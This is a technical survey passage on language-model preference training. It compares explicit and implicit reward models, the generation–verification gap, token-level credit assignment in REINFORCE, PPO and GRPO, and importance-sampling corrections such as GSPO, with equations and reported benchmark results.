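A scorer is useful only if it accurately ranks responses it wasn't trained on. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of explicit reward models, which are separate scorers, and implicit ones, which are learned in the policy itself. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets, starting from the same three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs, nearly a tie, and in over 90% of those on the other datasets. There, the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

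Lin, Seto and colleagues ran two further tests, each changing one thing. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and collected new responses from a different model. The explicit model did better in both.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, until both kinds ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. Then they rewrote the responses in the test set. GPT-4.1 paraphrased them with as little overlap in wording as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. Other test sets changed the domain from chat to mathematics or code. Each accuracy below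 is an average over the six models and three training runs for each:

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH, mathematics | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

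The explicit model won all 18 comparisons on the original and the paraphrased chat responses. When the domain changed, the implicit model did as well or better on average. A second set of models, trained on mathematics from RewardMATH, showed a similar pattern. On the mathematics problems from RewardBench, which for these models were a change in wording rather than domain, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, about the same as guessing. On code the implicit models led again, 74.0% to 60.4%, and on chat both kinds were close to guessing.

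Each test set had only 200 pairs, so differences of two or three points mean little, but most of the differences here are far larger. On familiar data, Lin, Seto and colleagues found a tie, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points. One possible reason is that Razin and colleagues used few pairs and went through them five times, which gives a model more opportunity to memorise wording. Razin and colleagues don't know why implicit rewards do better on code and some mathematics. Their results support explicit rewards for new wordings of familiar tasks, but give no general reason to prefer them on unfamiliar tasks.

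Results from 2026 mostly point the same way but are less controlled. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4%, while four explicit reward models of similar size averaged between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models were trained on different data, so the gap could come from the data, the type of reward, or both.

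### Tokens and representations

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how a single training step on one pair changes the reward of some other response. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed, so that training changes only the linear head in one case and the token vectors in the other. For an explicit reward model, the change in the reward of a new response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ is proportional to

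$$h(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \cdot \big(h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-)\big)$$

A new response's reward rises if its representation is more aligned with the preferred response's representation than with the rejected one's. Individual tokens matter only through these representations, which largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of a good response tends to gain reward along with the original.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. When the training token comes from the preferred response, the coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same and can be negative if they differ, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. Raising the reward of a response that says "yes" can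 therefore lower the reward of one that says "certainly".

In a simplified case where every response is one token, an implicit reward provably learns nothing about tokens missing from the training data. Training changes only the vectors of tokens in the training pairs, so any two unseen tokens keep equal rewards, and accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%. An explicit reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if their representations are well organised.

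The effect was most extreme in a small experiment. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement, using four fixed ways of agreeing, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four of disagreeing. Both kinds of model were perfect on these phrases. On new phrases, such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The difference on UltraFeedback is about ten points instead of nearly a hundred, probably because real datasets contain much more varied wording.

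Razin and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. The pattern held when the explicit model averaged the representations at all positions instead of using only the last, and when the implicit model's formula left out the reference probability. They trained the whole network in these experiments, so the pattern doesn't depend on the assumption of fixed representations.

### Why training in two stages might help

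Swamy and colleagues mainly investigated how well the final policy writes, rather than how well a scorer ranks given responses. They found it puzzling that the usual two-stage method tends to produce better policies than DPO, since its reward model learns only from the same comparisons as DPO. By the data-processing inequality, neither the reward model nor new samples from the policy can add information about what people prefer.

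They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout so that a different algorithm couldn't explain the results. The offline version trained on the original human comparisons. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with an explicit reward model trained on those same comparisons, and applied DPO to the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the online policies' summaries more often, and a round of online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO. The online advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of human data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which suggests that the quantity of new samples doesn't explain the advantage.

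Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage to a generation–verification gap: a good response is easier to recognise than to produce. Their hypothesis concerns the amount of data needed for learning, whereas the complexity results for satisfiability concern computing time. In a maze, for example, a reward only has to favour paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to give the best direction at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the comparisons may be enough to find a good scorer but too few to find a good policy directly. The second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple scorers, while DPO searches among all policies. With unlimited comparisons, the advantage should disappear.

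On this view, DPO still faces the difficulty even if its policy is described as a reward model, because fitting the policy's logits means learning Q-values, not just a reward.

The hypothesis predicts no online advantage when recognising a good response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. Online training then improved the win rate by about one point at most. In a second test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written summary of the same post. A scorer for this task would need the human summary, and a model that had it could write it out. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

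The two-word result is better evidence than the ROUGE-L result. A reward model has no access to the human summary for a new post, so it may predict ROUGE-L poorly, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under any theory. Even the two-word result has another possible explanation, because very short answers reuse the same few words, which should also make an implicit reward more reliable.

Swamy and colleagues found more direct signs that scoring a summary is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good as one of the policy's size at choosing among several sampled summaries. On held-out human comparisons, explicit rewards did best, followed by sums of token log-probabilities, and then by the same sums with a reference model. They attribute this ranking to the generation–verification gap too, arguing that a token-level reward is more complicated to learn.

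### An implicit reward that can't write the answer

Razin and colleagues dispute the last step. They prove that an implicit reward can rank responses well even if its policy generates badly. If implicit rewards ranked badly because they must also learn to generate, one that ranks well should come with a policy that generates well. A policy can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every wrong one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model almost never produces a correct response, the policy can remain almost as unlikely to do so.

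For example, in the satisfiability task, suppose that the reference model writes random digits, then stops with probability 0.5 and otherwise adds some filler. A new policy writes the same random digits, but then stops with probability 0.9 if they satisfy the formula and 0.1 if they don't. The policy can do this easily because checking a finished assignment is fast. Among responses without filler, its implicit reward is higher for every correct assignment than for any incorrect one by $\beta \ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$. Yet its digits are as random as before. The main change is that it adds filler to wrong answers more often, which doesn't hurt its ranking accuracy if the comparisons never include filler.

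Razin and colleagues found the same separation in a trained model. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is NP-complete in general. The training set had 1,000 graphs of ten vertices, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new graphs, the implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. When the implicit model's policy was prompted to write a route for each training and test graph, it never produced a valid one.

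This is strong evidence against the generation–verification gap as a general explanation of poor ranking, but, as Razin and colleagues say, it is not evidence against the gap as an explanation of poor policies. If anything, it shows how bad the policy behind an accurate implicit reward can be, since the same network could serve as a scorer for reinforcement learning but would be useless for answering questions directly. The two accounts are compatible because reliance on wording can make implicit rewards worse at ranking, while the difficulty of generation can make DPO policies worse at writing.

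### Ranking accuracy and the final policy

Some experiments connect how well a reward model ranks responses with the quality of the policy it trains. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with repeated rounds of DPO on new samples, changing only which reward model labelled them. After two rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.09% to 13.86% with explicit labels and to 11.13% with implicit labels. The model that ranked better produced the better policy, but even the weaker one brought some improvement. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also concludes from controlled experiments that explicit reward modelling accounts for a substantial part of the advantage of repeated training on new samples.

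Ranking accuracy and win rate can also move in opposite directions. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its implicit reward kept getting better at ranking held-out pairs, but its win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. The paper also trained a policy by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, and for that policy the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested. But while both policies were still close to the reference model, the DPO policy had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

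He and colleagues attribute this to the data each method trains on. DPO uses real human judgments, but only of responses in a fixed dataset, which the policy's own responses gradually stop resembling. Reinforcement learning uses the policy's current responses, but a reward model scores them and may score them wrongly. Their results fit this explanation and suggest that DPO is a reasonable choice for small changes to a model. However, the results come from one dataset, so DPO may start to do harm at a different point on other datasets.

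The method of He and colleagues adds a term that scores the policy's new samples with the policy's own implicit reward. The gradient of this term is a multiple of the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, so depending on two settings, the term either rewards or penalises the policy for moving further from the reference model. They report better results than with DPO or reinforcement learning, but the term adds no new information about people's preferences.

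The advantage of online training over DPO also depends on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) compares ways of training language models to reason about which of several programs is correct. Its online method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several of the policy's responses to the same prompt. GRPO's advantage over DPO in selecting the best program shrank from 23.27 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 points for models with 14 billion. At the larger size, DPO used less than a quarter of the compute to match a version of GRPO that updates its samples less often.

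## Dividing one score among many tokens

When a policy learns from one score per response, the basic method multiplies every token's gradient by that score, even though a thousand-token response may have succeeded because of only ten tokens. The update is still correct on average, but its noise grows with the length of the response.

### The policy gradient

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$. Leaving aside the KL penalty, which developers can deduct from the reward, the aim is to increase

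$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. As Shen and colleagues point out, this is not an average over the policy's responses, so sampling can't estimate it directly. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ turns it into one, and the chain rule then splits the logarithm into tokens:

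$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The REINFORCE algorithm applies this formula by sampling a response, scoring it, and computing the expression in brackets. The expected value of the result equals the gradient, so the estimate is unbiased.

Tokens that had no effect on the reward get the same multiplier as the ones that decided it. This does no harm on average, because in any context

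$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

If the choice of a token doesn't affect the reward, the pushes towards and away from it cancel over many samples.

The cancelling can take many samples. Suppose a response consists of $T$ fair coin flips, each with its own logit, and the reward is 1 if the first flip is heads and 0 otherwise. The derivative of a flip's log-probability with respect to its logit is 1/2 for heads and −1/2 for tails. The true gradient is 1/4 for the first logit and zero for the others. In a single sample, the estimate for each of the other $T-1$ logits is 0, 1/2 or −1/2, with variance 1/8. The total variance grows linearly with $T$, while the true gradient stays the same size.

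Real networks share parameters between tokens, but the gradient terms of different tokens are still uncorrelated. If every response earned the same reward $c$, the true gradient would be zero, but the variance of the estimate would be $c^2$ times the sum of the tokens' average squared gradients, which grows with the number of tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *S2T-RLHF* and consider this kind of growth a structural cause of unstable training.

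### Baselines

Since the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is zero in every context, a developer can subtract any number from the reward without biasing the gradient, as long as the number doesn't depend on the token. Such a number is called a baseline. In the coin example, subtracting the average reward of 1/2 halves the variance at each irrelevant logit, to 1/16. Baselines matter more when rewards are far from zero. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the true gradient unchanged, but without a baseline, the variance at each irrelevant logit rises from 1/8 to about 27.6. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't prevent such an offset.

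A constant baseline leaves much of the noise. With 1,001 flips, it takes 1,000 samples to reduce the total variance to the square of the signal. A baseline that depends on the context works much better, and the natural choice is the value of the context, which is the average reward when the current policy finishes the response from that point. After the first flip, the value is 0 or 1, so subtracting it from the reward leaves zero for every later flip, and all the noise disappears. In this case, finer credit reduces variance without changing what the policy learns.

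These values are averages under the current policy, so they change as the policy improves, unlike the averages under the reference model, which gave the wrong target distribution. With the KL penalty subtracted from the reward, these values equal the soft values once the policy reaches the target.

### PPO, leave-one-out and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns the value function. As Lambert describes it, an additional copy of the model predicts, at each token, the reward still to come after KL deductions. The reward model's score arrives with the last token, and every token gets an error term

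$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $V$ is now the learned value, which is zero once the response has ended. The advantage of token $t$ is $\delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum is the reward still to come minus $V(s_t)$, which is unbiased but noisy. At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change in value counts, so there is less noise, but errors in $V$ bias the gradient. Reinforcement learning often also discounts distant rewards, but Lambert notes that language model training almost never does, because the score applies to the complete response.

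The value network takes memory and is hard to train well. Leave-one-out REINFORCE avoids it by sampling several responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others, so it doesn't depend on that response's tokens. GRPO also samples a group of responses, but it subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation. In both methods, every token in a response gets the same number.

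Suppose the model from the hospital note example writes four notes and three of them are consistent. The last two columns show PPO's advantages with $\lambda = 0$ and exact values, which are 0.66 at the prompt, 0.5 after "Michael" and 0.9 after "Robert".

| Note | Reward | Leave-one-out, both names | GRPO, both names | PPO, opening name | PPO, closing name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, Michael | 1 | +0.33 | +0.58 | −0.16 | +0.50 |
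| Michael, Robert | 0 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| Robert, Robert | 1 | +0.33 | +0.58 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Robert, Robert | 1 | +0.33 | +0.58 | +0.24 | +0.10 |

Leave-one-out gives the opening "Michael" +0.33 in one note and −1 in the other. Averaged over many groups, its multiplier for that opening is −0.16, the same as PPO's. As the policy learns to repeat "Michael", the value after that opening rises and the penalty shrinks.

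Subtracting the whole group's mean instead makes little difference. It gives 0.25 for a consistent note, which is 3/4 of the leave-one-out figure. Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, always matches leave-one-out up to a constant factor like this one.

The division matters more because it changes the weight of each prompt. One correct response among 64 gets a multiplier of 7.9 instead of 0.98. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ on each prompt, where $p$ is the chance of success, instead of the gradient of $p$. This favours prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Lambert describes this as a bias but adds that removing it reduces the weight of hard prompts, where the policy may learn the most from a rare success. GRPO usually keeps the KL penalty outside the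 division, so the effective $\beta$ also varies between prompts. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to the update.

Standard GRPO also averages the loss over each response's tokens. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer then gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 100-token wrong answer gets, which can encourage long wrong answers. The alternatives are to average over all tokens in the batch or divide by a fixed maximum length.

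### Extra rewards along the way

Tokens can also receive different credit if some of the reward is given before the response is finished. Potential-based shaping, which Rafailov and colleagues use in their proof about implicit rewards, adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, for some potential function $\Phi$. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

For example, a developer could add a reward of 0.3 when the hospital note opens with "Robert" and subtract it at the closing name, so every complete note would earn the same total as before. Without the subtraction, notes sampled from the target distribution at $\beta = 0.1$ would open with "Robert" 96% of the time instead of 55%.

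PPO's error term has the same form, with the learned value as $\Phi$. A poor choice of $\Phi$ doesn't change the optimal policy as long as each token's credit includes all later rewards in full. When $\lambda$ is below one, PPO gives distant terms less weight, so a wrong value function can bias the result.

Process rewards score the individual steps of a solution. Lambert explains that GRPO then gives a token the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. The behaviour this encourages depends on how the developer defines the step scores. Giving a reward of 1 for every correct step favours solutions with many small steps, because ten correct steps total more than three. If the scores instead estimate the chance of eventual success, the developer can avoid this problem by rewarding only the change in the estimate. A step that raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 receives 0.3, and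 a later mistake that lowers it to 0.2 receives -0.4.

Other methods split the reward model's score among the tokens. ABC uses the reward model's attention weights, while SCAR uses Shapley values, which divide the score according to each part's average marginal contribution. Even if the shares add up to the original reward, they can change the expected gradient, because a share computed from the complete response may depend on later tokens. Leaving that share out of the later tokens' credit can change the expected gradient, whereas leaving out a reward that was fixed before those tokens were generated would not.

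### Dividing the score by sentence

Chen and colleagues argue that dividing credit more finely can make training worse, because people judge sentences and claims, and a noisy score for the whole response contains little reliable information about single tokens. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It deletes one word at a time from each sentence, up to three times, and uses the changes in the reward model's score to estimate how much each sentence matters. It then calculates each sentence's share using a rule from bargaining theory. A small network divides that share among the sentence's tokens, with limits on how far any token can depart from an equal share.

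In practice, these shares multiply the response's ordinary PPO advantage. The multipliers average one within a response, which preserves the average size of the advantage but not the expected gradient. Because the multipliers depend on the sampled tokens, subtracting a baseline can also change the expected gradient.

The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. In the ablations, S2T-RLHF won 53.3% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 38.3%. A version that gave every sentence an equal share but kept the token network won 51.4% to 38.8%, so the bargaining step added little. Another version, which kept the bargaining step but divided each share evenly within its sentence, won 48.5% to 39.1%. In two further setups with smaller policies and other reward models, the full method won 58.1% to 28.4% and 56.8% to 29.8%.

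S2T-RLHF had a smaller advantage over ABC and SCAR than over ordinary PPO. With a separate reward model as the judge, it beat PPO on all five datasets but lost three of its ten comparisons with ABC and SCAR.

The evidence on stability is weaker than the evidence on preferences. Early in training, the average step-to-step change in the PPO objective fell from 0.0113 to 0.0010, but the reported spreads, 0.034 and 0.013, were larger than the averages. Late in training, S2T-RLHF had moved further from the reference model than ordinary PPO had. At a high learning rate, the rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while those of S2T-RLHF did not. This result fits the argument about noise but comes from a single illustrative run.

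These tests keep the reward model and the number of training steps fixed, which helps isolate the effect of credit assignment. But S2T-RLHF also gets extra information by querying the reward model about altered versions of each response. Each step also takes 81.5% longer, and ordinary PPO could sample more responses in that extra time.

### Token credit from implicit rewards

DPO adds up the implicit rewards of a response's tokens with equal weight. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) changes the weights during training. A small network sets each weight from the size of the token's current implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. High entropy suggests that the implicit reward is noisy. The weights within each response average to one, and the policy and the small network train together on the DPO loss.

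A short calculation motivates this weighting. If each token's reward estimate has independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$, the total has the least noise for a given amount of signal when the weights are proportional to $|r_t|/\sigma_t^2$, where $r_t$ is the true token reward. The true rewards aren't known, so Zhao and colleagues use the implicit rewards instead. These change a lot during training. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early on were still in that group late in training.

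Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 50.6% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 when trained with Se-DPO and 40.8% with DPO, both using pairs chosen by the reward model ArmoRM. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it scored 43.3% with Se-DPO and 36.2% with DPO. The largest Arena-Hard gain, from 30.4% to 42.6%, came with pairs chosen by a different model, PairRM. But the average score on MT-Bench, a third chat benchmark, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 with ArmoRM pairs and from 8.0 to 7.4 with PairRM pairs. Zhao and colleagues leave this drop for future work.

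When they froze the weights after the warm-up, the AlpacaEval 2 score was less than a point higher than DPO's. They conclude that credit has to change with the policy. But the warm-up covered only about 4% of training in their default setup, when implicit rewards were still small and noisy, so this version tests the effect of using early weights as much as the effect of fixing them. Fixed weights from a finished DPO run would be a fairer comparison.

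The reweighting also changes the objective. If two tokens have implicit rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, weights of 0.2 and 1.8 average one but raise the total reward from 1.0 to 1.64. Part of the effect may therefore resemble a change in $\beta$. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the partition functions no longer cancel between the two responses in a pair, so the loss only approximates the objective they start from. They also note that potential-based shaping can produce many sets of token rewards with the same totals. Se-DPO bases its weights on DPO's version of these rewards, which is a reasonable choice but doesn't follow from the comparisons.

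### Matching features of real text

Energy-based fine-tuning replaces the preference score with a comparison between the policy's samples and real text. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take a frozen copy of the starting model and use its internal activations at three depths as a long list of features, $\phi(x,y)$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x \Big\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta}[\phi(x,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\phi(x,y)] \Big\|^2$$

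where $p$ is the distribution of real continuations. The loss is zero when the policy's average features match those of real text for every prompt.

The training data usually contain only one real continuation, $y$, for each prompt. The method samples $n$ continuations from the policy and gives sample $j$ the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(x,\hat y_j) \cdot \phi(x,y) - \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne j} \phi(x,\hat y_j) \cdot \phi(x,\hat y_k)$$

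The first term is high when the sample resembles the real text, and the second lowers the reward when the sample resembles the policy's other samples. Suppose real text contains two answers equally often, and their features are perpendicular unit vectors. If the policy writes one of them with probability $q$, that answer's average reward is $1 - 2q$, which is positive only when $q < 1/2$. The optimum is therefore an even split, which no fixed reward could guarantee without a KL penalty.

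Each sample still gets a single score, and a REINFORCE update with a leave-one-out baseline applies it to all the sample's tokens. But the samples are only eight tokens long and start from many points in each real text, so the feedback is much denser than one score for a complete response.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) explain the motivation for the work in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, a plain-language account. Every real model predicts the next token with some error, and teacher forcing never shows how that error spreads when the model continues its own text.

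They compared the method with supervised training and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where code that passed its tests received a reward of 1. The table gives the best results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on coding benchmarks. Cross-entropy is the next-token loss on held-out solutions, so lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Solved in 16 attempts | Cross-entropy |
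|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Verifiable rewards | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Verifiable rewards did better on one measure, the success rate of a single random attempt. Reinforcement learning after an epoch of supervised training scored 52.9%, compared with 51.0% for energy-based training. On raw code without tests, where verifiable rewards weren't available, energy-based training scored 52.4% and supervised training 46.7%.

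The comparison with verifiable rewards mixes two changes, because energy-based training learns from reference solutions, while the verifiable reward depends only on whether tests passed. Training on reference solutions naturally helps a method when cross-entropy is measured on similar solutions. Energy-based training's advantage over supervised training is more surprising, since both methods had the same texts. It still achieved lower cross-entropy than supervised training when Jelassi and colleagues left the usual next-token term out of its loss. But giving the feature network random weights hurt results only modestly, so it isn't clear that the gains depend on features that capture meaning.

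The method's name comes from a version with a KL penalty. In that version, the optimum multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of a weighted sum of features. Khalifa and colleagues' method for changing the share of biographies about women has the same form. The experiments left out the penalty and tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method needs real continuations and a feature network, while a preference score requires neither. It also trains the model to resemble its examples, including their faults, and can't use a judgment that one response is better than another.

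### When finer credit helps

Finer credit should help most when a few tokens decide the outcome of a long text. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, using agents that write out their reasoning before each action in a game or online shop. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, actions made up only 4% of a 3-billion-parameter model's tokens. The paper's method, ActFocus, keeps the advantages unchanged but gives reasoning tokens less weight and uncertain action tokens more. It divides the weighted loss by the total weight so that changing the weights doesn't just make the loss larger or smaller.

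With PPO, ActFocus raised the final success rate in Sokoban from 26.2% to 37.5%. The largest gain, from 16.2% to 81.4%, was on small Sudoku puzzles with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The average gain was 17.0 percentage points with PPO and 34.6 with GRPO. We would expect this difference if credit assignment were the problem, because PPO's value function already distinguishes between tokens and GRPO doesn't. However, some of the GRPO gain came from avoiding a collapse late in training, and that collapse could have other causes.

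This test isolates the effect of credit assignment better than the tests of Se-DPO or energy-based fine-tuning, because only the weights change. It also shows that poorly chosen weights can hurt training. In the online shop, removing all credit from reasoning eventually made training collapse. With reasoning credit held fixed, weighting all action tokens equally gave a success rate of 29.7%. Moderate extra weight on uncertain actions raised it to 39.8%, but doubling that extra weight lowered it to 25.4%.

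A single score is usually enough when responses are short, sampling takes little compute, and the policy succeeds often enough for responses in a group to get different scores. In that case, more samples reduce the noise without changing the objective. A good value function becomes more useful as responses get longer or sampling takes more compute. Reweighting is riskier because it can change what the policy learns. Dividing a score differently cannot correct a reward model that scores the wrong response higher. Ordinary chat still lacks an experiment that compares dividing each score more finely with sampling more responses at equal computing time.

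## Old samples and the KL penalty, per token or per sequence

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, but training often uses responses from a slightly older version. To keep their hardware busy, developers generate a large batch of responses, split it into parts, and update the policy after each part. By the second update, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. The gap is wider for agents, because an episode of tool use can last several minutes while training continues.

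### The exact correction

Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that produced the samples. Importance sampling corrects the mismatch by multiplying each sample by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a complete response, the ratio is a product over tokens:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_t w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

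With this weight, the REINFORCE estimate is unbiased again, provided that the old policy could have written every response that the current one can.

However, small differences compound. If the current policy is 1% more likely than the old one to write each token of a 1,000-token response, the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If it is 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004. Usually some tokens become more likely and others less likely. If each token's ratio is 1.01 or 0.99 at random, the product mostly stays between 0.7 and 1.4. But if each is 1.1 or 0.9, the product still averages one but has a variance of about 21,000. A typical response then gets a weight of about 0.007 and a few get enormous weights, so the estimate depends almost entirely on those few.

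### One ratio per token

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token only its own ratio. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(w_t A,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

to the objective, where $A$ is the advantage, which in GRPO is the same for the whole response. The clip function replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. When the advantage is positive, the token's gradient disappears once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. When the advantage is negative, the gradient disappears once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Clipping therefore stops pushing a token's probability in a direction in which it has already moved far. It places no upper limit on the ratio of a token with a negative advantage.

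A token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token, but not for how often its context comes up. Suppose the reference model generated the samples in the four-response example and the policy has since reached the target at $\beta = 1$. The policy now opens with b 60% of the time, but only 20% of the samples do. The second token's ratio doesn't correct for this shortage, so the gradient is biased. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, note that classical theory still guarantees improvement if the two policies are close enough.

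### GSPO

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the token ratios with one number per response, their geometric mean:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log w_t\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If every token is 1% likelier, $s$ is 1.01 at any length. The method, GSPO, puts $s$ in the clipped objective in place of $w_t$, so every token in a response gets the same weight and clipping drops whole responses.

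Zheng and colleagues argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which is the complete response. They also object that GRPO bases each token's weight on a single sample from that context, while importance sampling relies on averaging many. This objection is weak, because the average over a batch can be unbiased even if every context occurs only once. GRPO is biased because it ignores how much more or less often each context would occur under the new policy than under the old one. GSPO doesn't correct this bias either, because it stabilises the sequence's probability ratio by taking a root of it, and the result differs from the exact ratio.

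Taking the root also changes the scale of clipping. Zheng and colleagues let $s$ fall 0.0003 below one or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. GSPO's upper limit corresponds to a full ratio of about 1.5 for a 1,000-token response and about 55 for a 10,000-token response.

Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with both GSPO and GRPO and reported the results as learning curves. For the same compute, GSPO reached higher training rewards and better scores on a mathematics competition and two programming benchmarks, although it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same response had changed, so token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO needed an extra procedure that reused the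 earlier choices of subnetworks, while GSPO trained stably without it. Zheng and colleagues also used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models that Alibaba released.

Other groups have found smaller differences. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and GSPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 39.7% and GSPO 39.3% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 53.1% and 53.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method, which mixes the two kinds of ratio and clips each separately, scored 44.3% with the smaller model. But CISPO, which caps token ratios without discarding the tokens, scored 43.8%, so most of the gain over GRPO doesn't require a sequence-level ratio.

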